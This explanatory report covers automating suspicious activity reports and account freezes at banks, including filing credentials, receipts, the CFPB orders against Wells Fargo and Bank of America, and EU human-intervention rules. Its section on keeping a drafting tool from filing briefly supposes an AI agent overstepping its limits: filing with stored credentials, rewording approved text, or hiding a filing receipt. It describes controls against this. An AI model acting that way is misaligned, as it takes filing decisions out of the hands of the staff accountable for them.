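In another answer, FinCEN says a short statement is enough in most cases to document a decision not to file a report, if a bank chooses to document it at all. Regulators often used to require substantial paperwork for these decisions, and enforcement lawyers were known to second-guess banks that had not justified them exhaustively, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), a law firm's analysis. Automated filing therefore saves less time than it did when closing an alert took longer than reporting it.

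### "Noncomplex" reports

Congress had already gone further than the OCC in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. Section 6202, which the consultancy Guidehouse lists as "Additional considerations for suspicious activity reporting requirements", requires FinCEN to establish streamlined processes, including automated ones, for filing "noncomplex categories of reports" where appropriate. *Review, then Reform?*, an account of the Act by the law firm Ballard Spahr, explains that these processes must reduce the burden on filers without making the reports less useful to law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

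Ballard Spahr imagines a system that would send a report directly to FinCEN whenever a transaction exceeded a set amount. This would be a faster threshold report and would not require a finding of suspicion. Whether structuring is also "noncomplex" depends on what a structuring report must show. In 2019 the OCC thought the underlying judgement lacked complexity, but that view is harder to defend if the bank needs evidence of the customer's purpose.

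FinCEN does not appear to have set up any such process. In April 2026, its web page *The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020*, which lists the bureau's steps under the Act, had entries for sections 6206 and 6212 but none for section 6202. The list is not conclusive, because some measures, including the October 2025 answers, appear under a general heading on modernisation.

### The April 2026 proposal

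FinCEN has instead concentrated on a wider reform of the compliance programmes that financial institutions must run. It published its proposed rule on 10 April and took comments until 9 June (FinCEN, 2026). FinCEN's summary of the rule lists five main reforms, none of which mentions AI.

According to the summary, a bank could move attention and resources from lower risks to higher ones, and examiners and auditors could not substitute their subjective judgement for a risk-based and reasonably designed programme. FinCEN also wants supervisors to distinguish defects in a programme's design from defects in how the bank carries it out. A bank could use these provisions to defend letting software file structuring reports while analysts work on fraud rings, but the provisions would not themselves permit filing without review, which remains a question under the SAR regulations. The lawyers Gonzalez,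 Kleiner and Tsao (2026), in *AI And AML*, nonetheless describe the current rulemakings as favouring "responsible innovation".

The Federal Reserve had not joined the other banking agencies in April but made a matching proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Its supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and give less weight to "isolated, technical, or immaterial" ones. This may help analysts more than automated filing. If an analyst leaves a branch out of one report, the mistake is isolated, but software with the same fault will repeat it in every report, and an examiner could reasonably call that systemic.

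The rule was still a proposal on 23 October 2026, according to Haque (2026) in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, who also reported a debate over whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or weaker. Once FinCEN issues a final rule, a 12-month implementation period will follow, according to National Law Review.

Two Republican members of the House, Financial Services Committee chair French Hill and Warren Davidson, want the final rule to address AI openly. They wrote to FinCEN on the last day for comments, urging it to let institutions use AI throughout their programmes, according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI* (2026). A bank will save no money if its analysts must repeat everything its software does, and Hill and Davidson argued that regulators had too often inhibited the use of AI by requiring parallel processes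 that undermine the commercial reason for adopting it.

The two members put the sector's compliance costs at an estimated $59 billion a year. They also complained that old thresholds and current enforcement push banks to file tens of millions of low-value reports, and asked FinCEN to clarify which SARs it does not need.

### More automation or fewer reports

The OCC expected the bank's plan to make structuring reports more consistent and free analysts to work on patterns that need a person. It also thought the police might get better data sooner. According to WilmerHale, many banks believed that regulators expected a structuring SAR whenever a customer's smaller cash transactions added up to more than $10,000, so they often filed one. That practice also supports automation, because if an analyst always reaches the same answer, the review protects nobody and software can reach that answer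 for much less money.

The same history supports the objection that automation will multiply low-value reports about innocent people. WilmerHale notes that banks often filed such reports on small businesses and restaurants with legitimate cash. Since banks were expected to drop customers with many SARs, some of these businesses may eventually have lost access to banking. The firm, which welcomes the new guidance as relief for institutions, gives no figures, so the scale of the harm is unknown, but producing the same reports faster would not fix the problem.

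Automation could also make the problem worse by loosening the limit that analysts' time puts on how many reports a bank can produce. When one more report takes almost no work and a missed one may bring a penalty, the bank has good reason to set its monitoring scenarios to flag more activity. The customer, who does not know about the report, cannot object.

Filing many reports has some value because, as Ballard Spahr points out, police benefit from a large store of transaction data, which becomes more valuable as investigators use AI to find patterns in it. A report that looks worthless when filed may later connect two suspects. But this is a reason to collect data about cash, which threshold reports can do without recording a suspicion against anyone.

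Treasury officials now argue against high-volume filing. When FinCEN (2025) released the joint answers, John Hurley, the under secretary responsible for financial intelligence, promised to "de-prioritize low-value activity". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent introduced the April proposal by complaining that Washington had measured success by "the volume of paperwork". National Law Review reports that Davidson, who wants more AI in compliance, has also called the BSA "a bloated surveillance machine". Software would meet all these concerns if it separated innocent cash from criminal cash more accurately, but it would add to the paperwork if it only made filing cheaper.

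The objection is therefore stronger against the 2019 design than against automated filing in general. A bank could require its scenarios to include some evidence of purpose, exclude customers whose similar deposits an analyst has already cleared, and have staff decide whether they would have filed each sampled report. In the invented example, that last check would find about 75 reports in a sample of 250 on people whom an analyst would have cleared. The bank could then tighten its scenarios, but FinCEN would still hold the reports the software had already filed.

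## Signatures, credentials and acceptance by the authority

A bank that files reports without reviewing each one still has to get them into the government's system. This takes four separate steps, which software often puts behind one "Submit" button.

Filing the SAR on the restaurant owner involves several steps. The bank must give someone a filing role in FinCEN's system (authority to use the channel), and whoever has the power to decide must agree to this particular text (approval of the content). In some fields, a named person must also sign a statement to the authority that the filing is true or complete (certification). Finally, the bank's computer must send the file to the government's (transmission). One employee can do all of this in a minute, but different people or systems can also handle different steps. A clerk may have a login without the power to approve anything, and a server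 can send a file even though it can't be charged with making a false declaration.

### FinCEN's batches

A bank can file many reports in a batch, a single file containing one or more reports of the same type. According to FinCEN's *Batch BSA Filing*, the filer signs the batch with a PIN associated with a user ID. One signature can therefore cover two hundred SARs, even if the signer hasn't opened any of them.

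Oracle's product manual *Submitting E-Files at FinCEN* describes the PIN as a way to ensure that only authorised individuals submit SARs. On that description, the PIN shows that the sender was authorised to use the filing channel. It is poor evidence that anyone approved the report's contents, and it is not a declaration that they are true.

According to FinCEN's *XML Batch Testing Procedures*, a bank can also automate the direct connection through which it sends files to FinCEN's server, leaving users little to do. The product described in Oracle's *Submitting the E-File at FinCEN* has a setting for automatic or manual submission. In automatic mode, the software places the file in a designated directory, and FinCEN's system collects it from there. In manual mode, an employee logs in to FinCEN's website and submits the file. A buyer who wants to know whether the product files by itself will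 learn more from this setting than from a description of its AI model.

### EDGAR's tokens

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, receives companies' disclosures through its EDGAR system. The SEC's rule *EDGAR Filer Access and Account Management* (2024) requires everyone who acts for a filer to have individual credentials from Login.gov, a government sign-in service that asks for a further proof of identity besides the password. Filers had to follow the rule from 15 September 2025.

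Each filer must appoint account administrators, who manage its account and can submit filings. It can also authorise other users to submit, and can delegate filing to another firm. Once a year it must confirm that everyone with access is still authorised. A company needs a notarised power of attorney to appoint an outsider, such as an employee of its filing agent, as an administrator.

Software can file with the SEC through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets programs communicate. Each submission requires a filer token and a user token, which are codes that a program presents in place of a password, according to API Evangelist's *SEC EDGAR Submission API API*, a third-party copy of the SEC's technical description. The filer token belongs to the company. Computershare's *EDGAR Next FAQ*, written for clients of its filing service, explains that the user token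 belongs to one named person with one email address.

The filer token expires after a year and the user token after 30 days, according to insightsoftware's *Generate API Tokens*. To replace a user token, the person has to log in again. Tomascak's *Adding EDGAR Next Tokens* describes another filing program, in which the user pastes in both tokens and the software validates them and retrieves their expiry dates. With valid tokens stored, a program could file for weeks while the person who supplied the user token is away.

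The tokens show whose access the software used, but they are not a statement about the filing's contents. Separate SEC rules govern the signatures inside a document, so a company's annual report can carry the chief executive's signature and still be submitted to EDGAR with a junior employee's token.

### Form 8879

American tax filing ties transmission much more closely to a declaration of truth. When a tax firm files a client's return electronically, the client signs with a five-digit PIN, which the firm or its software may generate. If the firm enters the PIN for the client, the client must review the return and sign Form 8879, which authorises the firm to use that PIN as the client's signature. The firm may enter the PIN before it receives the signed form, but it may not submit the return until it has the form.

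The IRS draft of the form for December 2026 has the taxpayer declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have examined a copy of the return and that it is "true, correct, and complete". In a separate paragraph on the same page, the taxpayer allows the firm to transmit the return. A single signature covers both the certification and the permission to send.

An earlier IRS version of the declaration included the qualifier "to the best of my knowledge and belief", which the December draft omits. The IRS may still change the draft. If it does not restore those words, clients who cannot follow the software that produced their return will be signing a declaration without that qualifier.

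The tax firm signs too. According to Publication 1345, the IRS handbook for e-file providers, preparers declare under penalties of perjury that they reviewed the returns the firm prepared. The firm may let software generate its PIN and may sign Form 8879 by rubber stamp or computer program, but it remains responsible for the signature. The taxpayer, however, must sign the form by hand or with an electronic signature.

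Firms sometimes file a return before the client has signed the authorisation. The Tax Adviser, a professional journal, describes a client who is out of town and tells the accountant by phone to send the return. The client may have approved the content, but an accountant who files on that call breaks the IRS rules, which require the signed authorisation first.

The firm must keep the signed form for three years. For an electronic signature, the software must record an image of the form, the time and the signing method. If the client signs remotely, it must also record the client's login and IP address.

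Once the client has signed and the firm has everything it needs, the firm may not hold the return for more than three days under IRS rules. Software could send the return overnight without a person present. However, the IRS requires manual entry in one case, when a taxpayer's IRS-issued identification number differs from the number on their wage form. Someone must type in the number from the wage form, and the firm should check that its software does not fill in the IRS-issued number instead.

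### The EPA's rule on signatures

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts electronic reports on matters such as emissions, waste and water discharges. eCFR's *Cross-Media Electronic Reporting* (2005), Part 3 of the EPA's regulations, covers reports to the agency and to the state, tribal and local programmes it authorises. A company reporting directly to the EPA must use a system the agency has designated. Anyone who would have had to sign the report on paper must provide a valid electronic signature, which binds them as a handwritten one would.

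Part 3 is more detailed about the systems that states, tribes and local governments run. Such a system must be able to produce evidence, good enough for a criminal trial, that the company submitted the report knowingly and not by accident. It must also be able to prove that each signer had the opportunity to do the following:

- read the report's content in a human-readable format;
- read the certification statement at the time of signing, including any warning about criminal penalties;
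- review the "copy of record", which is the version the authority received, with its signatures and time of receipt, and repudiate the report on that basis.

The EPA has applied the same standard to one of its own systems. *Determination that EPA's Proposed NetDMR System is Consistent* (O'Neill, 2007) found that the planned system for reporting water discharges met the standard.

The rule requires only an opportunity to read. A plant manager who scrolls past sixty pages of measurements without reading them has had that opportunity, and the system's log will be proof of it. Still, the rule excludes software that shows the manager only a summary and a button.

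Part 3 also treats a signing code as compromised if the code "is available for use by any other person". Suppose the plant manager stores his code in a reporting agent so that the agent can sign monthly reports while he is away. Software is not a person, so the agent's own use may not compromise the code. But if an engineer or a vendor employee can read the stored code, it is compromised, and a signature made with it is not valid. A report without a valid signature does not satisfy the reporting requirement.

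The manager is also at legal risk because, under Part 3, proof that someone used a particular code is enough to establish that its owner meant to sign. On that wording, he could be bound by a signature he never saw, on a report that failed to meet his company's duty.

### Who sends the report under Article 69

The American SAR regulation requires the bank to report but lets it decide who sends the report. Article 69 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027, specifies the sender. Its first paragraph requires banks and other regulated firms to report suspicions to the national financial intelligence unit, the office that receives such reports. Directors and employees must cooperate where applicable. Under the sixth paragraph, the compliance officer "shall transmit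 the information", which makes that officer responsible for sending the firm's report.

Article 69 does not mention software or state whether the compliance officer must submit the filing personally. A strict reader would take "shall transmit" as a task the officer cannot delegate to a server. A more practical reading is that the officer may use a server as they might use a clerk, provided they control what it sends. Large banks will surely prefer this reading. But if a vendor runs the connection and the officer can neither see the queue nor stop it, the bank will struggle to show that the officer transmitted anything.

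| Channel | Who must act | What the signature or credential attests | Record | Can software submit with nobody present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN batch filing | A user with a filing role, or staff who set up the server connection | That an authorised user submitted the batch | Acknowledgement file | Yes, over the server connection |
| EDGAR | A person with individual credentials, who renews the user token | Whose access the software used | Tokens and a list of authorised people, confirmed yearly | Yes, while both tokens are valid |
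| Form 8879 | The taxpayer, then the tax firm | That the return is true, correct and complete | Signed form, kept for three years | Yes, after the taxpayer signs |
| EPA, Part 3 | An authorised signer, if the paper version needs a signature | Whatever the certification on that report states | Copy of record, in state, tribal and local systems | It can send a signed report, but the signer must control the signing code |
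| EU, Article 69 | The compliance officer | The article sets no signature | Not set for ordinary reports in this article | The article does not address it |

### What a receipt proves

An authority that accepts a report has usually checked only the file. FinCEN's *Bank Secrecy Act Electronic Filing System BSA E-Filing Batch Validation* describes automatic checks on fields and business rules. Depending on the severity of any problem found, the system accepts the submission with warnings or rejects it completely. If the SAR on the restaurant owner gives Tuesday's deposit as $6,900 instead of $9,600, it should pass, because $6,900 is a valid amount. The receipt will be evidence that the bank filed on time, but not that the report is correct.

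Rejection can do more harm, because the bank may believe it has filed. Say a bank's server sends a batch of 40 SARs, including the restaurant owner's, on the evening of 8 April, and one report has a serious error. If FinCEN rejects the whole batch, the other 39 reports are unfiled too. An employee finds the error message on Monday 13 April. By then the restaurant owner's report has missed even the later of its two possible deadlines, 11 April.

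A filing tool has to check whether the authority accepted each filing. Oracle's *Saving E-File Acknowledgments from FinCEN* notes that FinCEN generates no acknowledgement file for a rejected filing, so a program that only reads acknowledgements will miss rejections. FinCEN sends validation errors in a separate message file over the server connection. The tool should therefore keep a case open until the acknowledgement arrives, and alert somebody if it is late.

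Part 3 defines "transmit" as conveying a document so that the recipient gets it in a format its system can process. By that definition, a company has not transmitted a garbled file, even if its own software has logged the file as sent.

The IRS treats an accepted return as filed and a rejected one as not filed. If a return submitted by the due date is rejected, the taxpayer can correct and resend it up to five days after that date. If they have to file on paper instead, they have until the due date or ten days after notice of the rejection, whichever is later. If the tax firm cannot fix the problem, it must take reasonable steps to tell the client within 24 hours.

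One rejection can also cause another. A tax firm can link a client's state return to the federal one. If the IRS has not accepted the federal return, it also rejects the state return, and the state tax agency never learns of the attempted filing.

In Europe, misreading a receipt could also lead a bank to release money too early. Under Article 71 of the EU regulation, a bank must hold a transaction it suspects until it has reported it and followed any instructions from the authorities. The bank may then go ahead, after assessing the risks, if the financial intelligence unit has not objected within three working days of the submission. If a tool counts those days from a file that the unit's system rejected, the three days could pass without the unit having received a report.

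Part 3 requires state systems to send the receipt to at least one address with access controls different from those of the account that filed. An intruder or overreaching agent that files from a manager's account therefore cannot hide the receipt just by emptying that account's inbox. FinCEN delivers its acknowledgements through its own secure messaging service, so a bank that wants the same protection should have staff check that inbox through an account its filing software cannot use.

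### Keeping a drafting tool from filing

The most reliable way to stop a drafting tool from filing is to give it a login that can't file. An instruction in the tool's prompt is less reliable because the model can misread it. The tool can write drafts into a queue, and a separate program that does no drafting can hold the filing credential.

FinCEN's filing system lets a bank limit what an automated account can submit and sign. FFIEC lists separate roles for submitting batches of SARs and batches of currency transaction reports, so a bank could let an automated account submit only currency transaction reports and reserve SARs for accounts that employees control. Users also need a messaging role to obtain the PIN used to sign a report. If the drafting tool's account has neither that role nor anyone else's PIN, it cannot sign.

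EDGAR separates the permissions differently. In the chart of roles that Gibson Dunn's *EDGAR Next* reproduces from the SEC's release, a technical administrator's only function is to manage the filer token. The user token must come from someone who may submit filings. If a company gives these roles to different people, neither can connect a new program to EDGAR alone. A company that connects directly must have at least two technical administrators, but that rule does not require both to agree.

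Separate logins do not help if the text changes after a person has approved it. For example, an analyst approves a report, the drafting tool rewords the narrative an hour later, and the filing program sends the new text under the old approval. To prevent this, the system must tie each approval to one exact version of the report. It usually does this with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the whole file. Changing a single character changes the string. The system stores the hash with the analyst's approval. Just before sending the report, the filing program recalculates the hash and refuses to file if the two differ.

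A bank that files in batches needs to do this for each report, because the batch file does not exist yet when the analyst approves a case. A signed FinCEN batch form displays a message that nobody can now alter it, but this protection comes too late to help, because it covers whatever text was in the form at signing, including text the analyst never read.

The IRS requires firms to lock a signed electronic record against changes and to link the signature to it, so that nobody can move the signature to another document. It allows small corrections to the return itself without a new signature. The taxpayer must sign again only if total income or adjusted gross income changes by more than $50, or if the tax, withholding, refund or amount owed changes by more than $14. These thresholds work because the key results of a return are numbers. A suspicious activity report has no comparable threshold,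 because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of its narrative without changing any dollar amount. Any change should therefore send the report back to the person who approved it.

Corrections made just before filing are a particular risk. A tax firm that has only collected a finished return from a client may fix spelling mistakes, misplaced entries, transposed digits and arithmetic errors. If it finds an error and makes a more substantive change, it becomes the preparer of the return and must sign as such. A filing program that corrects whatever the validator rejects without alerting staff could therefore make the firm the preparer without any employee deciding that it should be.

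Expiring tokens limit how long a mistake in permissions can last. If a company accidentally leaves a user token where its drafting agent can find it, the agent will lose access when the token reaches EDGAR's 30-day limit. But 30 days is a long time for software that can prepare a filing in a minute. A company could keep the EDGAR tokens in its own filing program and have that program issue the agent a permit that covers one approved hash and expires within an hour.

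Expiry also gives no protection if the agent can renew the token. The company should keep the proof of identity that Login.gov asks for on the person's own phone or security key, and never in an email inbox that the agent can read. But a short-lived token may lapse on the evening a report is due, when the only person who can renew it has gone home. A company that relies on these tokens needs a second authorised person available on those evenings, or it may be tempted to give the software a permanent login.

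## Tools that freeze accounts, stop payments or change settings

Control execution directly affects someone's bank account or a computer system in use, whereas a wrong figure in a filed report stays in a government database until the bank corrects it.

The hold on the restaurant owner's payroll has the usual five steps. The trigger is a rule or score that the bank set in advance, in her case the alert on cash deposits just under $10,000. Within seconds, at two in the morning, the software stops her transfer. The bank should then notify her that the money has not gone out and tell her whom to call. At nine, an analyst reviews the hold and decides whether it was justified. If it wasn't, the bank releases the money.

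A bank normally reviews a SAR before filing it, but it often freezes an account first and reviews the freeze later. Freezing first makes sense because a thief can empty an account in minutes and the bank may never recover the money. But if the freeze is a mistake, an innocent customer suffers the consequences until the review, and the bank cannot undo them by amending a form.

Two settlements from 2022 describe in detail how these steps can fail. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US federal consumer finance law, reached one with Wells Fargo and the other with Bank of America. Neither bank admitted or denied the agency's findings.

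### Wells Fargo: every account frozen over one deposit

From at least 2011 to October 2016, Wells Fargo used an automated system to identify accounts with suspicious deposits. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022). A customer who deposited one bad $400 cheque could therefore lose access to his wages and savings.

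The freezes left more than a million customers without their money for at least two weeks on average. Wells Fargo ended them only by closing the accounts and returning the balances, so the customers had to find another bank. The order required the bank to pay each customer at least $150 in compensation. The total for the freezes is over $160 million, or roughly $160 a customer. The bank also paid a $1.7 billion penalty, but that penalty covers failures in car loans and mortgages too.

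In its press release, the CFPB blamed "a faulty automated filter's determination". The order, which is the legal text, doesn't call the filter faulty. It says the filter identified accounts "for employee review", and it criticizes Wells Fargo for freezing everything when the bank could have held a single deposit.

The order addressed that criticism by requiring Wells Fargo, when it suspected that a deposit was fraudulent, to hold that item or use another restraint short of a full freeze, if this was reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank could still block all payments in and out when the circumstances called for it. The order does not describe the employees' review, but their involvement evidently did not keep the freezes narrow.

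### Bank of America: a filter in place of an investigation

During the pandemic, Bank of America ran the prepaid cards that 12 states used to pay unemployment benefits. When a cardholder reported a transfer they had not authorised, federal law required the bank to investigate in good faith. Until late September 2020, its staff might compare where the transfer was made with where the cardholder lived, check cash machine footage or call the cardholder.

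Claims surged that summer. On 28 September the bank replaced this work with an automated fraud filter, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) against it. If a claim met any one of the filter's three indicators, the bank automatically concluded that no error had occurred and froze the account. Someone who reported a theft could therefore lose both the claim and access to the rest of their benefits. The frozen account would not accept new benefit payments either.

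The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes the filter as "a simple set of flags", so the case did not depend on advanced AI. The bank also had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying real fraud would take a detailed review of specific accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable".

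According to the order, the filter rejected about 188,000 claims from cardholders whom the bank had wrongly turned down. People went weeks and sometimes months without benefits. Some fell behind on phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

The order gives most detail on California, where the later steps also failed:

- **Notice.** The letters rejecting claims did not mention the freeze. From December 2020 the bank sent a second letter several days after freezing an account, and some customers never got one.
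- **Review.** The bank did not investigate further before rejecting a claim. It also ran the filter over more than 11,000 claims that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.
- **Release.** Customers generally had to prove their identity again through the state's benefits agency, which had not known about the filter beforehand. In August 2020 the agency was answering and resolving 1% of its calls.

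Until March 2021, people could bypass the state agency only by getting a hardship complaint to the bank's executives through a politician, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press.

From 4 October to 2 December 2020, the software had the opposite fault and did not freeze the accounts it had flagged. When the bank discovered this, it froze them on or about 17 December, except where the customer had asked for reconsideration or the bank had already reversed its decision. A cardholder could therefore spend normally for two months and then lose access because of an old flag. Before a bank carries out a backlog of missed actions, it should check whether the reasons for them still hold.

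From 18 March 2021, the bank used a block instead of a freeze. A block also stopped every transaction, but the customer could lift it by proving their identity directly to the bank. The unchanged filter kept rejecting claims until June.

| Measure | What it stopped | How it ended | What the customer could not get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on one deposit, which the 2022 order required of Wells Fargo where it was enough | Use of that deposit | The bank clears or rejects the deposit | Usually a few days |
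| Bank of America's block | All transactions on the card | The customer proved their identity to the bank | Payments missed in the meantime |
| Bank of America's freeze | All spending and new benefit payments | In California, usually through the state agency | Weeks or months of access, and sometimes a home or car |
| Wells Fargo's freeze | All money in the account and the customer's other accounts | The bank closed the accounts and returned the money | Two weeks or more of access, and the account |

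The CFPB treated both banks' freezes as unfair practices. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The agency also considered it abusive for the bank to take back credits on claims it had already paid, because customers could not protect themselves.

The order forbids Bank of America to freeze an account "solely based on the results of an automated fraud filter". This applies only to prepaid cards for unemployment benefits, not to ordinary current accounts. It is also debatable whether a freeze is based "solely" on the filter if an employee glances at the result before clicking "freeze".

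### Whether the orders still stand

Wells Fargo (2025) announced on 28 January that the CFPB had terminated its order against the bank, almost 11 months before the order's three-year term would have ended.

The Bank of America order appears to be still in force. It lasts until at least July 2027 unless the CFPB ends it sooner. As of 24 June 2026, the agency's *Bank of America, N.A* page showed no termination. The CFPB does note terminations on such pages, including one on the same bank's mortgage data, which shows that an order ended on 5 June 2025. The OCC fined Bank of America $125 million over the benefit cards in a companion order. *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses* (Hill, 2026) reported that the OCC has since terminated that order.

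A third case followed the same course. In December 2023 the CFPB ordered U.S. Bank to pay $20.7 million for freezing unemployment benefits in 2020 until customers verified their identities. The bank defended the freeze as an anti-fraud measure introduced after a 40-fold increase in the benefits it had to distribute. The CFPB ended the order years early, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. In terminating it, the CFPB (2025) noted that the bank had paid its penalty and taken steps to prevent new violations.

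Each order bound only the bank that signed it, and because the orders were settlements, no court tested their reasoning. The ban on unfair practices applies to other banks whether or not the orders remain in force, but it protects consumers, and the restaurant owner's hold is on a business account, not one for personal, family or household use. She would have to rely on her contract with the bank or on other law, and her unpaid staff may not be the bank's customers.

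### Why most freezes can hit honest customers

A filter that classifies nearly every account correctly can still freeze mostly honest accounts. Suppose a bank has one million accounts, 0.1% of which are fraudulent, and its filter detects 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. If the bank freezes every flagged account, it will freeze 900 fraudulent accounts and 9,990 honest ones.

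| | Accounts | Frozen by the filter | Left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,890 | 989,110 |

The filter freezes 10,890 accounts, of which 900 (8.3%) are fraudulent. It freezes about 11 legitimate accounts for every fraudulent one. Legitimate accounts outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistaken freezes.

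A vendor could truthfully describe this filter as 99% accurate, but to learn how it will affect customers, a bank should ask what share of the frozen accounts are fraudulent. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth of its current level would help a great deal, but the filter would still freeze the accounts of 999 honest customers and 900 fraudulent ones.

The result depends heavily on which accounts the filter examines. If a bank ran the same filter only on 100,000 theft claims, 20% of which were false, it would stop 18,000 false claims and reject 800 honest ones, so about 96% of its rejections would be right. This is the best argument for what Bank of America did, because fraud in the benefits programme was real and included false claims.

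The order's figures suggest that the bank's filter was far less accurate than the invented one. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the bank would have needed nearly 19 million honest claims to wrongly reject 188,000, which is implausible for about eight months of claims on one bank's benefit cards. The order does not include the number of false claims the filter stopped, so readers cannot calculate from it what share of the rejections were correct.

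### What a short hold changes

If each freeze in the million-account example lasts 14 days, close to the minimum average at Wells Fargo, the 9,990 honest customers lose a total of 139,860 days of access.

Now suppose the software places only a one-day hold, and an analyst must review the account before the hold can continue. Say the analysts judge 90% of cases correctly, whether or not the customer is honest. They release the accounts of 8,991 honest customers after a day and wrongly keep 999 frozen for the full 14 days. The total time that honest customers' accounts are frozen falls by 84%, to 22,977 days.

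| | Freeze for 14 days | One-day hold, then review |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customers frozen for 14 days | 9,990 | 999 |
| Days of access lost by honest customers | 139,860 | 22,977 |
| Fraudulent accounts still frozen after a day | 900 | 810 |

The analysts also release 90 fraudulent accounts that the filter had caught. Releasing money is sometimes as hard to undo as holding it, since a thief who regains access may move everything within a day. The bank must weigh these losses against about 117,000 days in which honest people could not use their money. A narrower hold reduces both harms. If it stops only large transfers to new recipients, the customer can still buy food and pay the usual rent, but a fraudster cannot empty the account.

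The review also needs staff. At 20 minutes a case, 10,890 reviews take 3,630 hours, or a year's work for about two analysts if the alerts arrive evenly. If they all arrive in one week, as they might during a wave of fraud, the bank needs about 90 analysts. Bank of America's staff called detailed review unmanageable during such a surge, and they may have been right about their capacity. But the bank let the freezes continue without the review, so the shortage of analysts harmed cardholders.

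A hold needs a rule for what happens if it reaches its time limit before anyone has reviewed the case. If holds end automatically, a backlog exposes the bank to fraud, so managers will soon add analysts. If they continue automatically, the backlog keeps customers from using their money, and the bank has much less reason to clear it. Automatic release with a cap on large transfers seems the better default for money that people live on.

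Regulators also punish banks for monitoring too little. On 13 October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America for violating anti-money-laundering and sanctions law. When the bank finally lowered the thresholds in its monitoring system, it projected that investigations would double and that it would need roughly 750 more staff, according to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026).

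The bank was faulted in 2022 for acting against too many people on too little evidence, and in 2026 for investigating too few. The two findings are compatible because a bank can increase monitoring without freezing more accounts. FinCEN noted in the 2026 case that a bank can respond to a risky customer by monitoring them more closely, limiting particular products or closing the account. The bank must still respond in proportion to the risk, and all of these options require people to review the cases.

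### Human intervention under EU law

The American orders dealt with freezes after the harm. The EU has written a general rule in advance, in the anti-money-laundering regulation that applies from July 2027. Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) lets banks and other regulated firms adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, on these conditions:

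- the system uses only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence, meaning the checks it must make on its customers;
- certain decisions are subject to "meaningful human intervention", to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate;
- the customer can obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicion report.

Article 76 of the regulation requires human intervention in decisions to enter, refuse or maintain a business relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, and to increase or decrease the due diligence on a customer. It does not require a person to intervene in the decision to file a suspicion report, although the regulation makes the compliance officer responsible for transmitting the report.

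This protects customers at the points where they gain or lose a service, but it leaves a gap for anyone whose bank reports them on an automated suspicion, since they can neither see nor challenge the report. A report can lead a bank to reconsider keeping the customer. Human intervention then returns, but the person who intervenes may be reading a file in which the software's suspicion already looks like an established fact.

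Freezes are harder to classify because the list does not name them. An "occasional transaction" is one outside a continuing relationship, such as a stranger sending cash abroad from a counter. A bank that stops an existing customer's payroll is therefore not refusing an occasional transaction, and a one-day hold does not end the relationship. A freeze like Wells Fargo's, which lasted until the bank closed the account, looks much more like a decision not to maintain the relationship. The case that a person has to intervene is stronger when a freeze is longer and wider.

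The article doesn't settle when the intervention must happen either. If its purpose is to ensure accurate decisions, the person should intervene before the decision takes effect, at least when the bank is about to close an account. A bank might argue that a review the next morning is enough if it can reverse everything by then. That argument is easier to accept for a held payment than for a closed account with cancelled cards and returned direct debits.

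The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers some of this gap. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A freeze that stops somebody paying rent very probably has such an effect. The law makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A bank will presumably cite Article 76 as that authorisation, which makes the article's conditions more important.

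Having an employee take the final step does not by itself exempt a firm from Article 22. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, perform or end a contract.

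The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks. If a bank closes nearly every account that scores above 90, the score effectively determines the outcome, so the vendor may be making an automated decision even though a bank employee signs each closure. The judgment concerned credit, not money laundering, so a vendor could still argue that Article 76 authorises what it does.

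### Telling the customer without revealing the report

A customer who suddenly cannot use her account will ask why, but the bank may have recently filed a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) about her. Banks have worried that an honest answer would break the law. After federal regulators asked for ideas on payment fraud in 2025, commenters asked how banks could be open with customers while keeping SARs confidential.

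FinCEN and four other federal agencies issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* on 2 September 2026. It states that the ban on revealing a SAR does not cover the underlying facts, transactions and documents on their own, even if someone who knows the reporting rules could deduce from them that the bank had filed one.

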